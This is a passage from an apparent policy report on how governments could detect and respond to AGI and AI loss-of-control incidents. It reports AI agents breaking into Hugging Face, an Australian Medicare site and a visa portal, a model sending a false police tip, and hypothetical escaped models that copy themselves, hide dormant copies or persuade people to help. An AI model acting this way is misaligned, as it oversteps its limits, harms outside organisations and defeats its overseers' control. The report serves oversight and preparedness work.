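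Jackson argues that the benefits of winning the race to AGI would build up gradually, so the winner would lose part of its lead before it could put the new capability into service.

### What would settle the question

A decisive cyber strike would become more plausible if a model kept winning tests like "Zero Energy" while a skilled security team tried to catch it, if Irregular's evasion score rose sharply, or if models succeeded against fully hardened targets. If models kept finding more flaws but still got caught about half the time, the case for a decisive strike would stay weak.

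The length of the lead is easier to check. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027, the estimates of a four-to-eight-month lead will look about right. If they still can't by 2028, the lead will have been longer than the 2026 figures suggest.

The evidence on whether submarines can be tracked would mostly be secret, because a navy that learned to track them would not announce it. Outsiders might still notice how nuclear powers reacted. If several of them suddenly moved money from submarines to mobile missiles, or gave submarine crews more freedom to fire without orders, it would probably be because officials with access to the secret evidence had become worried.

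## Whether governments would see AGI coming

If a lead in AI lasts four to eight months, a government that hears of a breakthrough half a year late may find that rivals have already caught up. Strategic warning means notice of a major threat early enough for leaders to act. To get it, intelligence officers decide in advance which observable signs, called indicators, would suggest that a forecast development is under way. Indicators of a coming invasion might include fuel convoys and field hospitals. Most indicators of AGI, such as unpublished test scores or a sudden fall in the number of people needed to run an experiment, would be inside private companies.

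### Five ways to watch

Proposals for monitoring AI progress mostly use one of five methods.

| Method | What it would observe | Who would collect it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular intelligence assessments | Rival states' AI programs and published research | Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon | Progress since the last edition, and much of what American companies keep private |
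| A dedicated warning cell | A list of indicators, checked every day or week | A small staff from several agencies | Signs that aren't on the list |
| Required reporting of internal capabilities | Test results and incidents, including those from unreleased models | A regulator | Whatever the company has not noticed or tested for |
| Staff placed inside companies | Unreleased models and the pace of research | A regulator or an outside evaluator | Projects the company hides, and companies abroad |
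| Tracking of chips and power use | The number and size of data centers | The Commerce Department, intelligence agencies and private researchers | Better algorithms, and what the chips are doing |

Congress has already ordered something close to a regular assessment. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, the Pentagon committee created by Section 1535 must forecast AI development and assess adversaries' progress. Its members are senior defense officials, so they will depend on intelligence agencies and companies for most of their facts.

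A warning cell would work faster, and Frelinger and Mueller's proposed National Intelligence Center for AI would do part of this job. But the cell's staff would have to choose the right indicators. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a discouraging precedent. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. A cell that expected AGI to appear as a chatbot with perfect test scores could similarly overlook a system that was mediocre at conversation but could run a research laboratory.

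Reporting requirements would give officials information that companies already have. In October 2024, Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project proposed in Time magazine that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in an unreleased model. This would address the worst gap in public data, the period when only the developer has the model.

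A government would see the most if it had staff inside the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and inspectors at an AI company could watch how much of the research people still did themselves. METR's study of Anthropic suggests what inspectors might learn, but Anthropic's redactions also show how weak their position is when they are there by invitation. Inspectors would also add to the number of people who could leak a company's secrets.

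Chips and power give the earliest sign of AGI, because a large data center takes a year or more to build and is hard to hide. They are also the least specific sign, because better algorithms let the same data center do much more work with no change in satellite images. Tracking them is therefore most useful for deciding which companies to examine more closely.

### Foreign and domestic labs under US law

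The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) exist largely to collect foreign intelligence. They can try to recruit an engineer at a Chinese AI company or intercept the company's messages, but they have much less freedom with an American company. Executive Order 12333, which has set the basic rules for intelligence collection since 1981, counts most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons", along with citizens and permanent residents. The order bars agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about such persons' domestic activities.

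The government also can't wiretap an American company under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act unless a court finds probable cause that the company is a foreign power or the agent of one. Making fast progress toward AGI doesn't meet that standard. The FBI can investigate a suspected spy at the company, but it can't extend that investigation to assess how good the company's next model is.

These limits on domestic surveillance were a response to abuses. Investigations in the 1970s found that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. A rule that let the NSA monitor American companies because their research was important would also be dangerous, since it could cover almost any advanced industry.

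US agencies cannot freely spy on an American company such as OpenAI, but they can use public information and whatever the company agrees to share. Congress can also require companies to report to a regulator, as banks and airlines do. President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, based its reporting requirement on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. The government has no practical way to make a Chinese company such as DeepSeek file reports, but it can spy on it.

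American intelligence agencies may spy on foreign labs, but they could still miss a breakthrough. A Chinese company could make an advance in software that changed nothing visible from outside, and only a few employees might know about it. American officials have to rely on testing agreements, reporting laws and what the company chooses to tell them to learn how close an American company is to AGI.

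### What federal testers can see

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the best-established access to companies' models. President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI made its predecessor the companies' main contact for voluntary testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that year. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that a model's refusals don't hide what it can do. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

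The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one of its newer tools, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with Scale AI, which tried them on about 30 models. The models were generally right about half the time, and they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The test helps in judging the danger from nonexperts with weapons, but it would not show whether a model could take over the work of AI researchers, which is closer to what a planner worried about AGI needs to know.

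Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, created a second, more secretive channel by setting up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to a first group of "trusted partners". The article objects that no outside expert can catch the NSA's errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers check the tests.

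The arrangement is voluntary. The White House finalized the details in August (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but had not published them by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Thirty days is long enough to fix some of the software flaws a model finds, but not to prepare the country for AGI.

Both channels also depend on the company to say which model is ready for testing. A developer could use a model to speed up its own research for months before offering it to a tester, and officials would most need to know about the model during those months.

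Allies have even less control over their access. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements, and in September 2026 it said that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The Trump administration had reportedly told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain regained access in October after lobbying Washington. The minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, avoided promising that the access would last.

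### What state laws make companies report

The United States has no federal law that makes companies report how capable their unreleased models are. Two states, including California, have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

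New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers.

California's summaries are the closest thing in American law to required reporting of internal capabilities. But they contain the company's own assessment of risks, and they go to a state emergency office, which may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. The law also defines incidents narrowly. They are mostly deaths, injuries and other severe harm, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI agent that broke into a government website without hurting anyone would probably not qualify.

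### Medicare files and visa applications

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get private data from one government institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. The timeline comes from government emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

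OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" and that how it notified the government was "unacceptable".

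In the second case, Anthropic told officials on October 8, 2026, that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's live website. Nobody processed them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a department official who put 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026, but MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. The longest delay between an application and Anthropic's disclosure was therefore either about 14 months or about five.

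Anthropic also disclosed that another model had sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught the message.

| Incident | Date | Company found it | Authorities told | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare website | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | 83 days |
| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 81 days |
| Visa applications | Disputed | Probably after July 2026 | October 8 | Up to about 5 or 14 months |

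In both cases with firm dates, most of the delay may have come before the company knew what had happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to report it. Under a California-style rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery, Australia would have heard by August 27, two weeks earlier but still 69 days after the breach. New York's 72-hour limit would have reduced that to 57 days. Reporting deadlines would help far more if companies also had to check their agents' activity promptly.

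Anthropic's earlier incidents support this. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic says the earliest incident was in April, but it didn't begin its review until July 23. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, noted in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first scan also missed a fourth incident, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

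The day after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told companies that disclosing such incidents was "not optional", but it did not name a penalty. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the demand in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

None of these incidents was a step toward AGI, and the harm was small. But outsiders didn't recognize them for months, even though the incidents left traces on other people's computers. A model that became much better at AI research inside its developer's own network might leave no trace outside it.

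### How quickly a warning goes out of date

Even accurate information loses value while officials write it up. If an agency takes six months to write a yearly assessment, the data are six months old on publication day and 18 months old when the next edition appears. METR's long-run estimate was that the length of tasks AI can do doubled about every seven months, but several estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months.

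If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in 18 months. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow about 6-fold. If AI could do a day's work when the agency collected its data, it could do about a month's work at the faster rate before the agency reported again, or six days' work at the slower one.

Suppose officials think that AI able to do a month's work (160 hours) would be dangerous, and want to be warned when it can do a week's work (40 hours). Going from 40 to 160 hours takes two doublings, or eight months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower. The table shows how much notice officials would get in the worst case, when AI reaches 40 hours just after the latest data collection.

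| Monitoring | Longest delay | Notice at four-month doubling | Notice at seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment, six months to write | 18 months | None; 10 months late | None; 4 months late |
| Quarterly assessment, one month to write | 4 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Monthly company tests, reported in 15 days | 1.5 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

The yearly assessment would give officials more notice if AI happened to reach 40 hours just before the agency collected its data. They would then have two months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. But a warning system that depends on lucky timing is a poor one. Quarterly assessments would add 14 months of notice in the worst case at either rate, and would cost much less than most of the preparations that depend on the warning.

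The example assumes that someone can measure a 40-hour time horizon, which METR cannot yet do reliably. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it would say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That could mean 20 hours or 200, a difference of more than a year of progress if time horizons double every four months. By comparison, when METR corrected its method in March, it lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, which is only a little over a month of progress at that rate.

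METR's tasks also come mostly from software work and have clear answers, so a long time horizon doesn't show that a model could run a company or win a war. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, so it doesn't show that anyone could rely on the model either. The measure is a good indicator of progress towards automated AI research, but a weak one of broader AGI.

### Recognizing the moment

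Governments could not settle whether AGI had arrived just by collecting better data. Frontier developers publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but these differ between companies, and Mengesha and colleagues say there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Officials who disagreed about the threshold could go on arguing while AI improved. Even if they chose a trigger that was easier to identify, such as AI developing its successor unsupervised, they would have to decide in advance who must report it.

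Mengesha and colleagues suggest testing a government's readiness with a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Officials have to say who would detect it and which agency would be responsible. In late 2026, the developer or the cloud company would probably know first, and the Medicare case suggests that even a developer trying to report it might send the warning to the wrong inbox.

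## Whether governments could act in an emergency

Officials who learned in time that a model had escaped from its developer would still need a plan, help from companies and a legal basis for any orders. Researchers have explored these needs in simulated crises and drafted plans to meet them. Governments can also learn from a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

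### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND "Day After AGI" exercise in which AI agents attack the United States. The two-hour runs took place over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and players did not have to prepare. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefed them on the crisis, they discussed options that their fictional staffs had drafted and recommended a response to the President.

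The crisis unfolds in two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

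The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about the attacker in the first turn could have prevented an effective response in the next.

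Players found some steps that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of military communications. But they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut them down. With nothing better available, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive action.

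Players thought the country lacked people who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system, infrastructure with secure communications and backups, and a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. In every run players wanted to disconnect systems, but some also wanted companies to keep developing AI for cyberdefense during the attack, so a plan would have to specify which data centers stayed on. In the two runs where players discussed public messaging, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, which might slow the attack but could also wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

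### Other crises and other players

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario in which nothing comes under attack. Players in its six runs first heard that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

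The players had to judge whether these claims were credible and what it would mean if China reached AGI first. Those who expected the first country to gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The best response for players in Two Moonshots depended on whether a company had AGI, while in Robot Insurgency it depended on who had attacked. The government had no quick way to check either of these technical facts.

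*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players' top priority was instead better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

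Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*) ran one table-top exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

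Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem. They had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. These results deserve some weight because the players were all senior officials, whereas most players in the Robot Insurgency runs were analysts.

### What the exercises cannot show

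Girven describes the program's aim as "not prediction but preparedness", so the exercises don't estimate how likely any of these crises is. Some of the findings also result from how the exercises were designed. For example, RAND found that players wanted to know who the attacker was, but it had withheld that information. The researchers also wrote both turns in advance, so players had little chance to prevent the second crisis by making good decisions in the first turn.

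Players could also ask for new capabilities without giving anything up. A real committee that wanted backup systems for food, finance and health care would have to find the money and persuade the companies that own the equipment. Players had little time in two hours to discover such obstacles. The Canadian exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios* lasted a full day, which is still short for a crisis that could go on for months.

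The runs described so far did not compare players who had a plan with players who did not, so they cannot show that a plan would help. Smith and colleagues suggest repeating the Robot Insurgency scenario with a tool for identifying the attacker, better protected infrastructure or a prepared response plan. That would be closer to an experiment, especially if RAND assigned players to the versions at random. For now, the best-supported finding from the exercises is that players in quite different crises repeatedly found they could not judge an AI system without its developer's help.

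### From detection to recovery

Researchers had started work on the plans before the exercises. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to urgent threats from AI. They borrowed from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or date. Later work has focused on loss of control, with which existing agencies have the least experience.

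Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Laws in California, New York and the European Union deal with reporting such incidents, but The Future Society, a nonprofit that works with officials on AI emergencies, says no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The division of work below assumes the model's developer is American and combines the researchers' proposals with what agencies and companies already do.

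| Step | Who would act | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer, a cloud company or a victim | Records of what the model did and where it went |
| Escalation | CAISI and intelligence agencies check the facts, and the Principals Committee advises the President | A copy of the model to test, earlier test results and engineers who know it |
| Containment | The developer, cloud companies and network operators, coordinated by the FBI and Homeland Security | A list of the accounts, passwords and systems the model could use |
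| Neutralization | The same companies, with government cyber specialists | Ways to recognize hidden copies |
| Recovery | Infrastructure operators and emergency agencies | A full account of the failure and evidence of a repair |

**Detection** of an escaped model depends mostly on its developer. Companies test and monitor their own models with limited outside checking, and a model may behave differently during a test, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends tracking computing resources and protecting employees who report dangers. Both measures would help if the developer failed to notice the escape or kept quiet about it, and companies took months to disclose some incidents in 2026.

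**Escalation** is the decision to treat the incident as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how many people it harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" is too small to count as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be. A government would need its emergency plan mainly for the bounded kind.

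The degree of lost control may not be clear on the first day, so the scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses warning signs instead. Level 2 means isolated incidents or several research findings that point the same way. Level 3 means consistent patterns across different uses. The signs of Level 4 include measurable harm and evidence that a model is hiding its actions.

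IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* put the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2. One could argue for a higher level because the incidents involved more than one developer and the break-in at Hugging Face did some harm, or reply that models under test are different from products in ordinary use. A scale narrows such disputes but does not settle them, so a plan also needs to name the person who decides the level.

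A government would also have to decide when to call on other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* proposes eight criteria, applied in order, for making that decision. The criteria would have to allow an early decision, because a warning is of little use to another government after the model has reached its networks.

**Containment** would start with the developer and cloud companies closing the accounts the model used. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of many resources before anyone notices. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that a rogue AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Responders could attack any of these, and the paper sorts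 the measures for doing so into three classes by severity.

- Class 0 includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems.
- Class 1 includes splitting or shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power.
- Class 2 includes cutting off electricity, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent an even worse outcome.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. If many trading or logistics agents set off a runaway chain of reactions in one another, disconnecting them may be enough. He wants automatic "circuit breakers" for these cases, like those that halt stock trading when prices crash. For an AI that adapts to each countermeasure, he prefers steps that officials authorize one at a time.

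This distinction is useful, but responders may not know at first which kind of incident they face. The escaped model in the example might be trying to survive, or it might be following a badly written instruction to keep a program running. The developer's records would be the best evidence, which is another reason for officials to get them immediately.

Officials will hesitate to order a shutdown that might do more harm than the AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that closing a regional network would cost $20 billion and would prevent $200 billion in damage if copies of the model were spreading through it. On average, closing the network is worthwhile if the chance of spread exceeds 10%. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers had backups that cut the cost of closure to $5 billion, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, and officials could act on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher makes the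 same argument without numbers, and it is one of the best reasons for spending on backups before a crisis.

**Neutralization** means removing the threat before lifting the restrictions. Suppose responders delete 990 of 1,000 copies of an AI, then reconnect the networks. If the remaining ten doubled every day, there would be more than 1,000 again within a week. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI resisting control might leave dormant copies on many devices or persuade people to help it, so responders might have to keep some restrictions for a long time.

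**Recovery** covers the damage done by both the AI and the response to it. Operators would restore systems from backups, and emergency agencies would help people who had lost power, medicine or food. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery by how fast services return, whether the government keeps functioning, and whether people remain free to choose what comes next. The developer should not decide alone when it can run the model again.

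### What to prepare first

A government could not afford every capability that might help in a crisis, so Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to choose. They collected 28 scenarios on loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks and seizures of power, and listed 65 capabilities a government might need. For each combination of scenario and capability, raters judge whether the capability would be relevant, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do.

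The team has rated only 13 capabilities so far, and 12 of them would need preparation in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them, so a single gap could defeat the whole response. Existing agencies could improvise more in biological and cyber crises, for which they already have staff and procedures.

Coordination between institutions was useful in more scenarios than almost any other measure, but it was decisive in only 4% of all scenarios, compared with 32% for cutting off a deployed AI system. Naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking contacts with AI companies would be sensible first steps that need few resources, but a government would still need a way to cut a system off.

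Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are tentative. They rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and their method does not establish when a government should act. Some of the necessary planning is already under way abroad. China's national emergency plan, for example, has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics since February 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

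### Whether a president could order a model stopped

A developer whose model had escaped would probably want the government's help to stop it. The government's legal powers matter more if the company disagrees that there is an emergency, or if stopping the model would cost it billions of dollars. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) ranked the laws that might help the federal government oversee frontier AI and concluded that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. The memo covered routine oversight, but the same laws are the obvious ones to try in an emergency.

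| Law | What it allows | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Giving government orders priority and allocating facilities for national defense | Only indirectly, and a company could sue |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demanding information from companies | No |
| Export Administration Regulations | Restricting foreigners' access to technology | It can take a model off the market, but the developer could still run it |
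| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Blocking dealings that involve foreign interests, if the threat comes largely from abroad | Possibly after a foreign attack, but probably not after an American company's accident |
| Communications Act, section 606 | Closing radio stations in a national emergency, or wire networks in war or a threat of war | It might cut some of the model's connections |

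Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, against Anthropic in early 2026 during a dispute over military use of its Claude models. He probably meant Title I, the Act's main power to compel companies, according to Lawfare. Business Today (2026) explains that a president can make a company accept and prioritize paid government contracts, but typically cannot seize the company or dictate every aspect of a product's design.

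The Act is therefore better suited to making a company supply AI than to making it stop. A government lawyer could argue that the power to allocate facilities covers data centers, and that the government could force the model off their computers by ordering the computers handed over. A court might reject such an indirect use of the law. The extension in force during the dispute ran only through September 2026, so the government could use the Act after that only if Congress had renewed it.

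On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company disabled both models for all customers rather than try to screen them by nationality. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

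The case shows that the government can act within days of a model's release. But the order did not require Anthropic to stop running the models, and its American staff could presumably have kept using them internally. An export order would therefore do little about a dangerous model that its developer had never released.

The order barring foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable also shows how a government might misuse a stronger power, or use it by mistake. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier, after the dispute over military use. Outsiders could not tell whether the order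 was a reasonable precaution. Later that summer, a Washington Post report relayed by natoaktual.cz described the restrictions on Anthropic, and others on OpenAI, as temporary.

Emergency economic powers would be hard to use for an accident inside an American company, because the emergency must come in substantial part from abroad. Emergency communications powers cover network facilities such as radio stations and telephone exchanges, and a data center is neither. A president might claim a general power to protect the country, as President Truman did in 1952 when he seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

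Courts can help more with copies of an AI model that have spread to other people's computers. In 2021, for example, the FBI got court permission to remove hackers' programs from hundreds of private computers. That would be a useful precedent for removing an escaped model, but it would not let the FBI stop a model running in its developer's own data center.

None of these laws clearly allows a president to order that. Congress could pass a narrow law letting the president halt a named model for a few days, with a judge's approval required for any extension. Such a law would be quicker to use in an emergency than a strained interpretation of a trade law, and harder to use against a company that had only displeased the government.

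### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' cyber skills without their usual safeguards. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the models' 17,600 actions failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites people familiar with the matter who said a talented human hacker would typically have needed a couple of weeks.

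Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that an agent had been in the company's systems for about two and a half days before the main attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had since improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It had also canceled stolen passwords, tightened access to its systems and reported the attack to law enforcement.

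Hugging Face published this disclosure on July 16. It had recognized the attacker as an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The public learned this eight days after the attack ended, about as long as the players in the Robot Insurgency scenario had to wait. Hugging Face had found out only that week, according to KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

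OpenAI could solve the mystery because it had records of what its models had done, and it chose to come forward. Neither would be likely if the attacker were a foreign government or a criminal running an open-weight model. Officials might then have to decide how to respond without knowing whether the attack was deliberate.

A plan should also cover the risk that AI models' safety guardrails will block incident responders. Business Standard reports that this happened to Hugging Face when it tried to analyze the attack with proprietary models, so it used a Chinese model instead. Relying on a Chinese model would be very awkward in a crisis where officials suspected China. Developers could avoid this problem by approving trusted incident responders in advance.

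The government's role is less clear. OpenAI said it had told law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, and one person familiar with the matter said the company had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. In the accounts published that July, officials received information while the two companies contained and investigated the attack. Officials may have done more in private, but nobody had to order OpenAI to stop a model or decide whether to shut down a network.

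OpenAI also chose who would review its conduct. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike to check what its models had done, and with METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess the models' behavior. Outside review is better than none, but an official inquiry could demand records the company did not want to share.

OpenAI needed time to understand the incident. It first treated the attack mainly as a security failure, but by September 25 it had concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Choosing between Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers and gradual escalation requires this kind of judgment while an incident is still going on.

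By then OpenAI had searched more of its models' past activity and notified dozens of other organizations about harmful or unexpected behavior. Some of the websites belonged to governments. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal reported that those affected included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the departments of Education and Commerce. The Commerce Department includes CAISI, which would probably have to examine an escaped model.

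## Who should control and protect frontier development

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI held the records of what had happened and chose who would review its conduct. Anyone who thinks this is too much discretion for a private company also has to decide how much of it the government should take over.

### Declaring AI a threat

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, such as the survival of the state, faces an existential threat, and asks for measures outside the normal rules of politics. The declaration succeeds only if it is accepted by the audience whose consent the speaker needs. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep problems in ordinary politics, where people can argue about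 them.

Participants in the American debate over AI have warned of different threats and proposed different responses. Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Commission warned that China might reach AGI first, and wanted a crash program. Others warned of stolen models or runaway AI, and wanted licenses or stricter security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that a supplier might withhold its product in wartime, and barred that supplier from defense work. Congress never funded the crash program, but Hegseth could bar the supplier first and defend his decision in court later.

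By late 2026 AI was therefore only partly securitized. The administration had used exceptional measures against one company but relied on a voluntary accord with the industry as a whole. Securitization theory is useful to planners because it treats the danger and the remedy as separate questions. An official can believe that Chinese spies want American models and still think that ordinary law is enough to stop them.

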